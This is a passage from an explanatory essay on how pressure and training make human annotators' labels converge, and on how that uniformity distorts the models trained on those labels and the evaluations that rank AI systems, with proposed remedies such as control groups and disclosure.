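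The organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, and a union has an interest in publicising poor conditions. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The accounts still help show how firms enforce their standards. A former worker for Outlier, an annotation platform, said their projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". The worker was a business expert, but the reviewer who marked down their answer was not. Managers often suggested that workers raise their average by earning more good scores instead of appealing.

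Some of the survey's findings suggest limits to how closely annotators can match their employer's standard. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some got no explanation when the firm rejected their work. Workers who never learn the expected answers can't easily copy them. They may instead rely on the guidelines, on what they imagine most colleagues would choose, or on a chatbot. Their labels could still converge, but toward a shared guess about the standard, which may be wrong.

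None of this research compares the labels people give under threat of a penalty with the labels the same people give without one. The research shows that annotators have a motive to comply and that some say they do, but not how much of the agreement in any dataset comes from compliance.

### When annotators have to settle their differences

Colleagues can also pressure one another. In September 2025, the Guardian published one worker's account of consensus meetings among Google's contracted raters. A single account can't establish how such meetings usually go, but they could make raters' judgments converge. If two raters disagree but have to settle on one answer, they will be recorded as agreeing, whether one of them spotted a mistake or simply gave in.

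Munir and colleagues criticise forced consensus but still recommend discussion. They cite a study of hate speech in conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of posts, and argue that local experts needed to talk to one another to bring out the context. Discussion preserves real differences if participants write down their own label first and can leave without agreeing, as the retina specialists did in Schaekermann and colleagues' study.

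### Certifying people only on items that can be checked

A firm could keep its certification test but limit it to items whose answers don't depend on interpretation. In the sarcasm example, it would leave out the sarcastic posts. Careful annotators from both groups match the standard on 85% of the remaining items, so 83% of each group pass and the second group keeps its 40% share, which leaves the pool's split over sarcasm unchanged. Applicants who skim match on only 70% of these items, and just 24% of them pass, so the test still removes most careless applicants.

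To get this benefit, the firm has to identify the checkable items correctly. The model's confidence is a poor guide, so the firm should give dissenters the rule, the context and the facts, and leave out any item on which they still disagree. This takes more work than letting a model write the answer key, but the firm only has to do it for the test items, not the whole dataset.

Annotators also need to know that the firm will score them only on checkable items. Otherwise they still have an incentive to comply, since someone labelling a joke will suspect a hidden test question. If they believe the firm, $h$ is zero for contested posts and they gain nothing by complying. Hourly pay alone does not remove the incentive, because an annotator on a fixed wage can still lose the job for disagreeing with the answer key.

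A test of this kind can't show whether people label contested items carefully. Someone could answer every factual question correctly and then click at random on the jokes, knowing that no one will mark those labels wrong. A firm can discourage this without an answer key by asking for a short reason on a sample of contested items, or by repeating a few of them weeks later. A reviewer would check that the reason shows the annotator read the post, whether or not the reviewer agrees with it.

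## What uniform labels do to the models trained on them

Suppose six in ten annotators used to call a certain kind of joke hateful and nine in ten now do. The majority label is the same, so a model trained on their labels may predict it as well as before. But the model will overstate how much people agree, may no longer distinguish the jokes people argue about from plain insults, and will rarely predict the minority's label.

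Labels can become more uniform because annotators have come to judge alike, or because a firm collects varied labels and keeps only the majority vote. Most experiments study majority votes, but their results should apply fairly well to annotators who judge alike, since in both cases the model trains on labels that look more unanimous than people's unaided judgments are. A firm can recover the variation lost in a majority vote if it kept the original labels, but not if its annotators all gave the same answer.

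### What a model learns from a 60–40 split

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Developers can train it on hard labels, which assign each item one answer, or on soft labels, which use the label distribution itself as the target. Either way, training usually minimises the cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_c p_c\ln q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of label $c$ in the target and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it. For any one item, the loss is smallest when $q_c=p_c$. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, soft labels push the model toward 60%, while a majority vote pushes it toward 100%. If annotators have converged on 90%, even soft labels teach it 90%.

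The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra loss from a wrong forecast:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

When people actually split 60–40 between two labels, the KL divergence between their split and a model's prediction is 0 if the model gives the majority label a probability of 60%, 0.31 nats if it gives 90%, and 1.18 nats if it gives 99%.

These errors matter whenever someone acts on the probability. Suppose a platform automatically hides posts that score above 80% and sends those between 50% and 80% to a moderator. After annotators converge, the model trained on their labels scores the disputed joke above 80%, so the platform hides it without the human review it used to get.

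Reward models have a similar problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 preference between two answers corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between their scores, and a 90–10 preference to a gap of 2.20. A chatbot trained on the second pair of scores gains more than five times as much reward for giving the favoured answer. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) cites research arguing that pooling people's preferences already tilts the outcome toward the majority. It also cites a team whose reward models distinguish users with divergent preferences. These models did 10–25% better than existing approaches, but the method needs people who still express different preferences.

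### Knowing which items are contested

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured what a model loses when it learns from majority votes. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained the same small language model separately on the majority votes and on the full distributions of labels, then tested each version on 467 new pairs. The main measure was the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of people's labels, which is high if the model spreads its probabilities more evenly on pairs where people disagree more.

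Kohli also tried a simple substitute, label smoothing, which adds the same amount of uncertainty to every item. With three labels and 30% smoothing, every item's target becomes 80% for the majority label and 10% for each of the other two.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from people's labels | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority vote with 30% smoothing | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.460 |
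| Full distribution | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Using the minority labels did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little reason to keep them. But the model trained on full distributions was much better at identifying the pairs people disputed. It kept this advantage when Kohli trained on 80 annotators' labels and compared the results with those of the other 20 (0.577, against 0.425 for majority votes). Smoothing brought the probabilities closer to the human split on average, but it did not help identify the disputed pairs at any of the five strengths Kohli tried. A firm whose annotators have converged therefore can't repair its data by adding the same uncertainty to every label afterwards.

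Learning which items are contested also takes many labels per item. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 51% in the entropy correlation. With 20 annotators, the second figure rose to 89%. In a further test on the safety of chatbot conversations, it was 62% with three annotators. These results come from people who labelled independently, and a pool of annotators with correlated errors would need to be larger.

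In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits for sentence pairs, hard-to-classify photographs and the politeness of texts. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.75% to 55.30% and left it about the same on the other two. The paper gives the average fall in KL divergence as 32%, but its results show falls of 32% for the photographs, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, an average of about 20%.

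### When the model loses nothing

Uniform labels do no harm if everyone would give the same answer after checking. Kohli notes that soft labels turn into hard ones as disagreement disappears, so paying for many labels on clear items wastes money. Soft labels can do harm when annotators disagree only because some made mistakes. Suppose five annotators look up whether two cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed, and each has a 20% chance of misreading the table. Soft labels would teach a model to be about 80% sure of a chemical fact, whereas the majority vote would be right 94% of the time. Training the annotators to an accurate standard would be better still.

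Some of the improvement credited to soft labels comes from corrected answers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that collecting more labels for an item can change its majority answer, so a model may improve just because that answer is now right. They asked 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image, and trained models on both the new majority labels and the new distributions. On ordinary handwritten digits that people disagreed about, replacing the old answers in the test set raised measured accuracy by about 3%, whichever labels the model had learned from. Soft labels improved accuracy further, but their larger benefit was better calibration on difficult images.

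Whether soft labels improve calibration depends on which labels are used to measure it. In Kohli's experiment, the model trained on majority votes was better calibrated against majority labels, with an error of 0.036 compared with 0.098 for the model trained on soft labels. But if 62% of people choose an answer, that test penalises a model for giving it a probability of 62%, because the test counts the majority answer as correct. The penalty is misleading if the other 38% had a legitimate reading rather than a mistaken one.

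Replacing people's labels with a model's may also make little difference on clear items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human annotators. In the studies whose annotators agreed more, the models' average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models therefore disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. A firm could use a model's labels for the clear texts and pay several people to judge the rest, but it would still need human judgments to tell which texts are clear, because the study used people's labels to sort them.

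### When part of the pool is missing

Entrance tests and penalties can leave an annotator pool short of people who read posts differently. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated how such a gap affects a classifier. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and simulated a population of annotators that was half lenient and half strict. With the bias set at 20 points, if 70% of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, a lenient annotator had a 50% chance of calling it offensive and a strict one had a 90% chance. The representative dataset had six lenient and six strict labels per tweet, while the most unbalanced had nine lenient and three strict.

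For that tweet, the expected share of "offensive" labels falls from 70% to 60% in the unbalanced dataset. The majority answer stays the same, but a model that learns the share will be off by 10 percentage points. In the simulation, models trained on unbalanced pools gave probabilities further from the real shares as the bias rose from 5 to 30 points, but their F1 scores hardly differed from those of models trained on the representative pool.

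The proposed remedy, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), comes from opinion polling. Each label from group $s$ receives the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the pool. With six lenient and three strict labels per tweet, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Strict labels should count twice as much, so PAIR copies each of them once. Models trained on the adjusted data were about as well calibrated for offensive language as models trained on the representative pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, the adjustment didn't help across the whole set of tweets. It did help on the tweets that divided the original annotators most evenly.

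PAIR can only amplify views that someone in the pool still expresses. In the earlier certification example, a 20-item test cut the group that read sarcastic posts as jokes from 40% of applicants to 16% of the pool. To restore the group's 40% share, each remaining member's labels would have to count 3.5 times as much as a colleague's. After the 100-item test, which left the group at about 1%, the factor would be more than 60, and a few people's mistakes would be treated as the whole group's opinion. If those few had learned to give the expected answer, copying their labels would not bring back the group's reading. The firm would also have to know who belonged to the group.

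### Annotators whose labels are hard to predict

Developers can build a model that predicts each annotator's label separately instead of averaging the labels. Some of these models work like film recommendation systems, using other people's labels for an item to estimate what label someone who hasn't rated it would give. In principle, this preserves minority readings that a majority vote would discard.

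Such models do worst for the people who disagree most with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and compared the errors for different annotators within each dataset. Squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others, with the full range of ratings set to 1. If the typical error for an average annotator were 20 points on a 100-point scale, it would be about 25 points for someone one standard deviation more prone to disagree. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference, so collecting more from dissenters might not close the gap.

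Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an algorithm can predict a conventional annotator from colleagues' labels but can't predict someone who clicks at random. The study doesn't separate careless annotators from thoughtful dissenters. Lowmanstone and colleagues still suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should focus on guidelines that raise agreement, though they acknowledge that they didn't test the effect. Such guidelines would probably improve the scores, partly by leaving fewer differences to predict. If every annotator gave the same label, a model of individual annotators could be perfectly accurate but would provide no more information than a single label.

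### Asking a language model for the missing disagreement

A firm with uniform labels might ask a language model to predict how people would have disagreed. A good prediction could serve as a soft label, but models have not predicted disagreement reliably. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which had been trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

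The researchers selected items on which at least a third of annotators had given the minority label. On these items, the reasoning models predicted the human split more accurately than the chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models' average error was 22 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 17 points, though the models had no indication that annotators were divided on every item. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models were not clearly worse than the chat models.

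Thinking step by step generally improved the chat models' forecasts, so it was not the problem in itself. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer makes a model less able to represent several defensible ones. In the sample of outputs they read, the reasoning models mostly wrote as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best language models on several of the datasets, but not all. The language models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may do better. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar gap between predicting the usual label for an emotion and predicting how unsure people are about it.

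Training chatbots on preferences may make their answers less diverse. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair was aligned, meaning its developers had trained it further on preferences between answers. Each model imitated 150 people choosing the colour they associated with each of 199 words. The researchers scored diversity by comparing how much the simulated people differed from one another with how much each one's own answers varied. No model reached the human score of 15.8, and alignment lowered the score by only about 0.5. Alignment also reduced diversity in a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, although a few non-aligned models reached the human level.

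These results don't show that uniform human labels caused the loss. Four of the five aligned models had learned from an AI's preferences. The fifth had learned from people's preferences, but its non-aligned partner gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left the partner out.

Labels written by a model can also be easy to learn even when they differ from what people see, so a high score on them doesn't show that they match human judgment. The digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues included images that a program had made by blending two digits, with labels from an older model. When people relabelled these images, the majority answer differed from the original label for about a third of them. On the images that divided people, a small network trained on the older model's labels reproduced those labels 88% of the time, while the same network trained on human majority labels reproduced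 the human labels only 57% of the time.

### A feedback loop between annotators and a model

If annotators learn from a model and developers then retrain the model on their labels, a mistake could pass back and forth between them. A simple example illustrates how much depends on whether the same annotators stay. Suppose annotators working unaided call one kind of joke harmful 60% of the time on average, while the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being harmful. In each round, annotators move 30% of the way toward the model's figure, and developers retrain the model to match the annotators' new average.

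In the first round, the annotators' average rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and so the retrained model gives 0.69. If the firm hires fresh annotators for each round, they start again from 0.6. With $h$ as the unaided average, $m_t$ as the model's figure after $t$ rounds and $s$ as the fraction of the distance that annotators move,

$$m_{t+1}=h+s(m_t-h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_t-h=s^t(m_0-h)$$

The model's error, its distance from the unaided average, shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09 and then to 0.027 because each new group of annotators adds unaided judgment.

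If the same annotators stay, the average stops moving after the first round, because they and the model are both at 0.69. But each annotator keeps moving toward that figure:

$$x_{i,t+1}=(1-s)\,x_{i,t}+s\,m_t$$

Each round shrinks the difference between any two annotators to 70% of its previous size, so the variance between them falls to 49%, 24% and then 12% of its starting value over three rounds. Annotators who began at 0.4 and 0.8 would be at 0.62 and 0.76 after the third round. A manager who tracked only the averages would think nothing had changed since the first round.

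The calculation assumes that annotators see the model's probability. If they see only the verdict "harmful", they move toward 1 instead of 0.9. The average among annotators who stay then rises from 0.6 to 0.72, then 0.80, then 0.86. The majority label is "harmful" every time, so retraining on majority labels never corrects the model. Bringing in new annotators no longer solves the problem either, because each new group moves from 0.6 to 0.72 and produces the same majority label. Discarding the distribution therefore removes the information that would have allowed the model to be corrected.

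It also assumes that everyone moves equally far. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* cites earlier work in which suggested labels made annotators agree more, which supports the direction of the movement but not the 30% figure. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, annotators who were sceptical of AI followed its suggestions less. Suppose half the annotators never move from an average of 0.6 and the other half move 60% of the way each round. The first retraining still gives 0.69, but the sceptics then pull the model back to 0.66 after the second round and 0.64 after the third. A firm that dismissed the sceptics for failing to match the model would remove this correction. An entrance test that admitted only people who already agreed with the model would prevent new recruits from correcting it.

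Finally, the loop assumes that developers retrain the model only on the latest labels. If they mixed in an equal number of labels made before annotators had seen any model, the first retraining would give 0.645 instead of 0.69.

### Cleaner labels or every annotator's label

Developers have good reasons to want cleaner labels. A model that learns from every disagreement also learns from annotators' careless mistakes, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, warns that such models can overfit the noise in a particular dataset. Collecting more labels per item also costs more, and Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so did not test whether the money would be better spent on labelling more items.

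One easy way to clean a dataset is to drop the items annotators disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, with two people per item. Removing the roughly 10% of items with the largest disagreements raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 when annotators compared two answers, and from 0.48 to 0.70 when they scored each answer separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev call the remaining data high quality. But removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

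The same annotators did both tasks but mostly disputed different items in each, with an overlap of 0.25 between the two sets. A firm that drops contested items will therefore drop different ones depending on how it asks the question. This also counts against the simplest argument for soft labels, because a label distribution records how people divided over one version of a question, and they might divide differently over another.

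Developers can get much of the benefit of keeping every annotator's label by training on the individual labels with the software they already use. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with ordinary training on single labels drawn from all the annotators' answers. Both had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority votes. When each item had only a few annotators, training on single labels predicted people's answers better than soft labels did.

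The argument for cleaner labels is convincing where someone can show that a label is wrong, and the remedy is to correct that label. For contested items, keeping each annotator's label is safer because the developer can still take a majority vote, or remove an annotator who later turns out to have clicked at random. The stored labels are useful for this only if annotators gave their own answers, so a firm that trains people toward a model also needs a regular supply of labels from people it hasn't trained that way.

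## What uniform labels do to the tests of AI systems

Developers also use annotators' labels to choose the best of several models, by checking how often each model's answers match the labels. A match is evidence that the model's answer is right, because an annotator who judged the item independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake as the model. It is weaker evidence if the annotator learned from the model.

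Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no items, and an unaided annotator is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right. When the two agree, the model is right 90% of the time. If the annotator adopts the model's answer on half of the items and judges the rest as before, she agrees with it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. When the two agree, the model is then right only 78% of the time.

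### How the better model loses

Suppose a firm compares two models on a contested task. Model A matches unaided annotators on 60% of items and Model B matches them on 65%, so B is better at predicting what people think. The firm's own annotators trained on A's answers, and they adopt A's answer half the time. If $u_X$ is the share of items on which model $X$ matches unaided annotators, $a_X$ the share on which it matches A, and $s$ the share on which trained annotators adopt A's answer, then model $X$ scores

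$$s\,a_X+(1-s)\,u_X$$

A always matches itself, so it scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. B matches A on 62% of items and scores 63.5%.

| | Match with unaided annotators | Match with Model A | Match with trained annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 65% | 62% | 63.5% |
| Model C | 58% | 90% | 74% |

A wins by 16.5 points, although B should have won by five. A would tie with B if annotators adopted A's answer on only about 12% of items. The bias also helps models that resemble A. Model C in the table, which might be A's successor or a cheaper copy, is the worst of the three at predicting unaided judgment but still beats B.

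The firm can't detect the problem from the trained annotators' labels alone, because people who had never seen A's answers but happened to agree with it on 80% of items would produce the same scores. Collecting more labels from the trained pool would only make the 80% more precise. The firm needs labels for the same items from a control group that never trained on A's answers. A would score 60% and B 65% against those labels, and A's 20-point gain with the trained annotators would show that they had adopted its answer on half of the items where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. In the New York experiment with vaccine conversations, the rise in GPT-4's F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 could be attributed to its suggestions only because other annotators had labelled the same quotes without them.

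The same bias can affect the decision to replace annotators with a model. The alternative annotator test, described earlier, compares how closely a model and a left-out annotator match the remaining annotators' labels. If two unaided annotators agree on 70% of items and Model A agrees with each of them on 60%, A fails the test. After training, the two annotators agree on 72.5% of items and A agrees with each of them on 80%, so A passes. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the test to projects where each person labels only a few items, uses simulations in which annotators have personal biases. A bias that all the annotators learned from the model is more dangerous than personal biases, because it makes the model look like a typical member of the group.

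Linguists met an older form of this problem when testing parsers, programs that label the grammar of a sentence. They often built the reference standards for scoring parsers by having people correct a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that the corrected labels leaned toward the parser's answers and could be worse than labels people made from scratch.

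A control group can show that labels have changed, but not whether they have improved. To find out whether some of A's 20 points are justified, the firm needs items with independently established answers, as in the randomised study proposed earlier. On contested items, nobody can establish that the trained annotators' labels are better, so the firm shouldn't present 80% as A's agreement with human judgment.

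### When an annotator would accept more than one answer

Even labels made without a model's help can lead to a wrong ranking of models if the form makes people choose one answer when they find several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects which model is chosen as a judge. An annotator who reads the post about banning immigrants may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible, because the guidelines don't mention sarcasm. If she has to pick one, the form doesn't record that she would have accepted the other.

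Suppose half the annotators think a post can only be toxic, and the other half think it can only be harmless. For a second post, everyone thinks both answers are reasonable and picks one at random. Both posts get a 50–50 split, but a platform that wants to hide any post for which most people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer should hide only the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice labels can't recover the full sets of answers people would accept unless the form says what to do when several seem right, for example by including a clearly defined "maybe" option.

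The lost information matters because people and models may settle these cases differently. If annotators give doubtful posts the benefit of the doubt and a model calls them toxic, the two will seem to disagree even when both would accept either answer. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on eleven tasks, such as rating whether comments were toxic or summaries were fluent. They gave each model every item ten times asking for one answer and ten times asking for all reasonable answers. When a model had answered that a summary was not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept the opposite answer ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

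On the toxicity task, the usual comparison put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Guerdan and colleagues instead compared the models' decisions about which comments to filter out with decisions based on every answer people would accept. Mistral Small came first in that comparison, and Claude was 30% less consistent with people. On the fluency task, one standard measure favoured a model whose error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger than the best model's.

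The datasets recorded only one choice per person, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted another answer, and they repeated the analysis with a range of assumptions. The 30% figure therefore shows how badly the usual method can go wrong, not how badly it normally does. Collecting both people's single choices and all the answers they would accept, for just 100 items, let the researchers choose judges almost as well as if they had complete knowledge of the acceptable answers. If a project has only single choices, they recommend comparing the full label distributions instead of the majority labels.

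Training on a model's answers could teach annotators to settle doubtful cases as the model does. Agreement would then rise even if they still thought both answers were reasonable. Asking them to tick every acceptable answer might show whether they have changed their views or only learned a convention, though Guerdan and colleagues didn't test the method for this purpose. An annotator who picks the model's answer but ticks both still finds the other one acceptable. If an annotator used to tick both and now ticks only the model's, they either no longer find the other answer acceptable or have learned not to say so.

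### More annotators per item can make the bias worse

One possible response to unreliable labels is to use more annotators. A Google study published in 2026, which Korn and Welty summarise, recommends more than the usual three to five per item for many tests. The researchers asked how to divide a fixed budget between $N$ items and $K$ annotators per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator they built from real datasets of toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjective tasks. For each item, the simulator produces human labels, answers from a model that follows exactly the same distribution as the human labels, and answers from a slightly worse model. The researchers then checked whether a statistical test could identify the better model.

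They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and between 1 and 500 annotators per item. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, report the smallest budgets that worked when 30% of the worse model's distribution was random noise:

| Dataset | Scoring by majority label | Scoring by full label distribution |
|---|---|---|
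| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

The money is better spent on more items if the aim is to predict the majority label, and on more people per item if the aim is to reproduce the range of opinion. Korn and Welty conclude that about 1,000 labels can be enough if a project chooses the right balance. With 120 people per item, though, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments. That may be enough in a simulation that adds noise to every item in the same way, but a real model may do well on insults and fail on sarcasm, and eight comments may be too few to reveal that.

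The advice also depends on annotators being independent. *Forest vs Tree* draws each label separately from the item's distribution. If annotators' errors have an average correlation of 0.1, then by the formula given earlier, ten annotators are worth 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2.

When annotators are trained on one model's answers, a larger panel can make the result worse. Suppose 30% of unaided annotators call a joke harmful, and Model A also calls it harmful. If trained annotators adopt Model A's answer half the time and otherwise use their own judgment, they will call the joke harmful 65% of the time. Under majority voting, a larger panel is then more likely to label the joke harmful, even though most unaided annotators would not.

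| Annotators on the panel | Chance of a "harmful" majority, unaided | Chance of a "harmful" majority, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 76% |
| 25 | 2% | 94% |

With a larger panel, the majority vote of unaided annotators is more likely to match the majority view of people in general, while that of trained annotators is more likely to match A's answer. In a very large panel, the trained majority would agree with A on every item where at least a few unaided people do. A's measured accuracy would approach 100%, and B's would approach 62%, the share of items on which it matches A.

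The Google team's later paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), drops part of the independence assumption. Its simulation resamples real annotators instead of drawing separate labels, so a harsh annotator stays harsh on every item. Tests then need more data. For toxic comments, which the same annotators had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot safety, where the difference between the models was smaller, even 50,000 labels were not enough.

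This correction accounts for annotators' personal habits, which tend to average out as a project recruits more people. It can't remove a bias that all the annotators learned from the same answer key, because every sample from the trained pool will have the same bias. A project should therefore establish where its annotators' judgments come from before deciding how many to hire.

### What published evaluations disclose

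Most published evaluations give too little detail for a reader to check for such a bias. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers that tested long-form machine-written text on people, looking in each for 20 details that would help someone repeat the evaluation. The papers came from six language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. The software engineer Spurthi Tallam cites this analysis in a Hindustan Times opinion piece that warns buyers not to treat "human-reviewed" as a guarantee.

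| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |

Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details, and none reported all of them. Among the papers that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers and 17% had annotators reach a consensus. Even a vague mention of a detail counted as reporting it, so the real gaps are probably larger. The figures cover academic papers and may not hold for commercial tests.

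Reporting of agreement may have improved over time. A 2019 review cited in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) found an agreement analysis in 18% of 135 papers, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on long summaries reported agreement. The three reviews covered different kinds of papers, so the rise to 46% is only a rough indication.

Better reporting of agreement would not be enough, since the trained annotators in the two-model example agree with one another more than unaided annotators do. Mei and colleagues asked 37 questions about each paper, but none about whether annotators saw a model's suggestions or who wrote the answers they trained on, so the analysis can't show how many evaluations have this problem. It does show that researchers increasingly use human labels to check models that act as judges. At EMNLP, one of the conferences, the share of papers that had people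 and a model judge the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. In these papers, labels influenced by the judge would make it look more reliable than it is.

Training annotators to a standard is ordinary, and Mei and colleagues did it themselves. Three of the five people who read the papers spent three weeks learning the task, comparing their answers with those of the two lead authors and discussing the differences. By the end, they matched the leads' agreed answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Readers can judge what that agreement means because Mei and colleagues describe the training and identify whose answers the three learned from.

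### What the makers of a test should disclose

Evaluators who rely on trained annotators should report who or what wrote the answers the annotators learned from, and name the model and version if it was a model. Readers can then check whether that model, or a closely related one, is among those being tested. Evaluators should also describe the training, including whether annotators could dispute the answer key and whether their pay or continued work depended on matching it.

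The report should give the pass rate of any entrance test, which shows how much selection could have changed the annotator pool. It should also state whether annotators could see a model's suggestion and whether they recorded their own answer before seeing it. It should give every model's score against unaided control labels next to its score against the trained annotators' labels.

All this fits into a short paragraph, which for the two-model example might read: "Forty annotators labelled 1,000 chatbot answers, with five labels per answer and no suggestions on screen. They had practised on 200 answers labelled by Model A and passed a test scored against Model A's labels, which 240 of 400 applicants passed. A control group of thirty people, who had practised on expert labels, labelled 500 of the same answers. Model A matched 80% of the forty annotators' labels and 60% of the control group's.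 Model B matched 63.5% and 65%, respectively."

Publishing each label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it would let others check for unusual annotators and model their habits. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets suitable for their later study because public benchmarks often leave out such codes. Firms may be reluctant to publish their answer keys because applicants could memorise them. But firms can disclose that a model wrote the key without releasing the questions.

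### What a control group costs

The control group is the main expense. Suppose each label takes five minutes and costs $1.25, as in the earlier calculation based on American data workers' wages. A test with 1,000 items and five labels per item costs $6,250. Another 500 unaided labels, one for each of 500 items, would cost $625 and measure a model's agreement with unaided annotators to within about four percentage points, which is easily precise enough to show that A's 80% should be about 60%.

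Showing that B is better than A takes more data because their real difference is only five points. With yes-or-no labels, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 1,200 unaided labels, each on a different item, which would cost $1,500. A test with 1,000 items would need more items. These estimates assume that the labels come from many people.

Control annotators also need practice with answers from experts, whose time is expensive. Without that practice, inexperience could explain why they differ from the trained group. A firm can't keep using the same people once they have worked to the model's standard, and some of the labelling needs supervision in case annotators secretly consult a chatbot.

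A control group may be more trouble than it's worth for a small project choosing between two cheap tools, though a statement that the annotators trained on one model's answers would at least warn readers. It is also unnecessary when the firm can check the models' answers directly, as with the chemistry of household cleaners. The expense is easiest to justify when a company uses agreement with people to claim that a model is safe, or to decide that a model can replace its annotators. After replacing them, the firm may have no unaided labels left to help it discover that the decision was a mistake.
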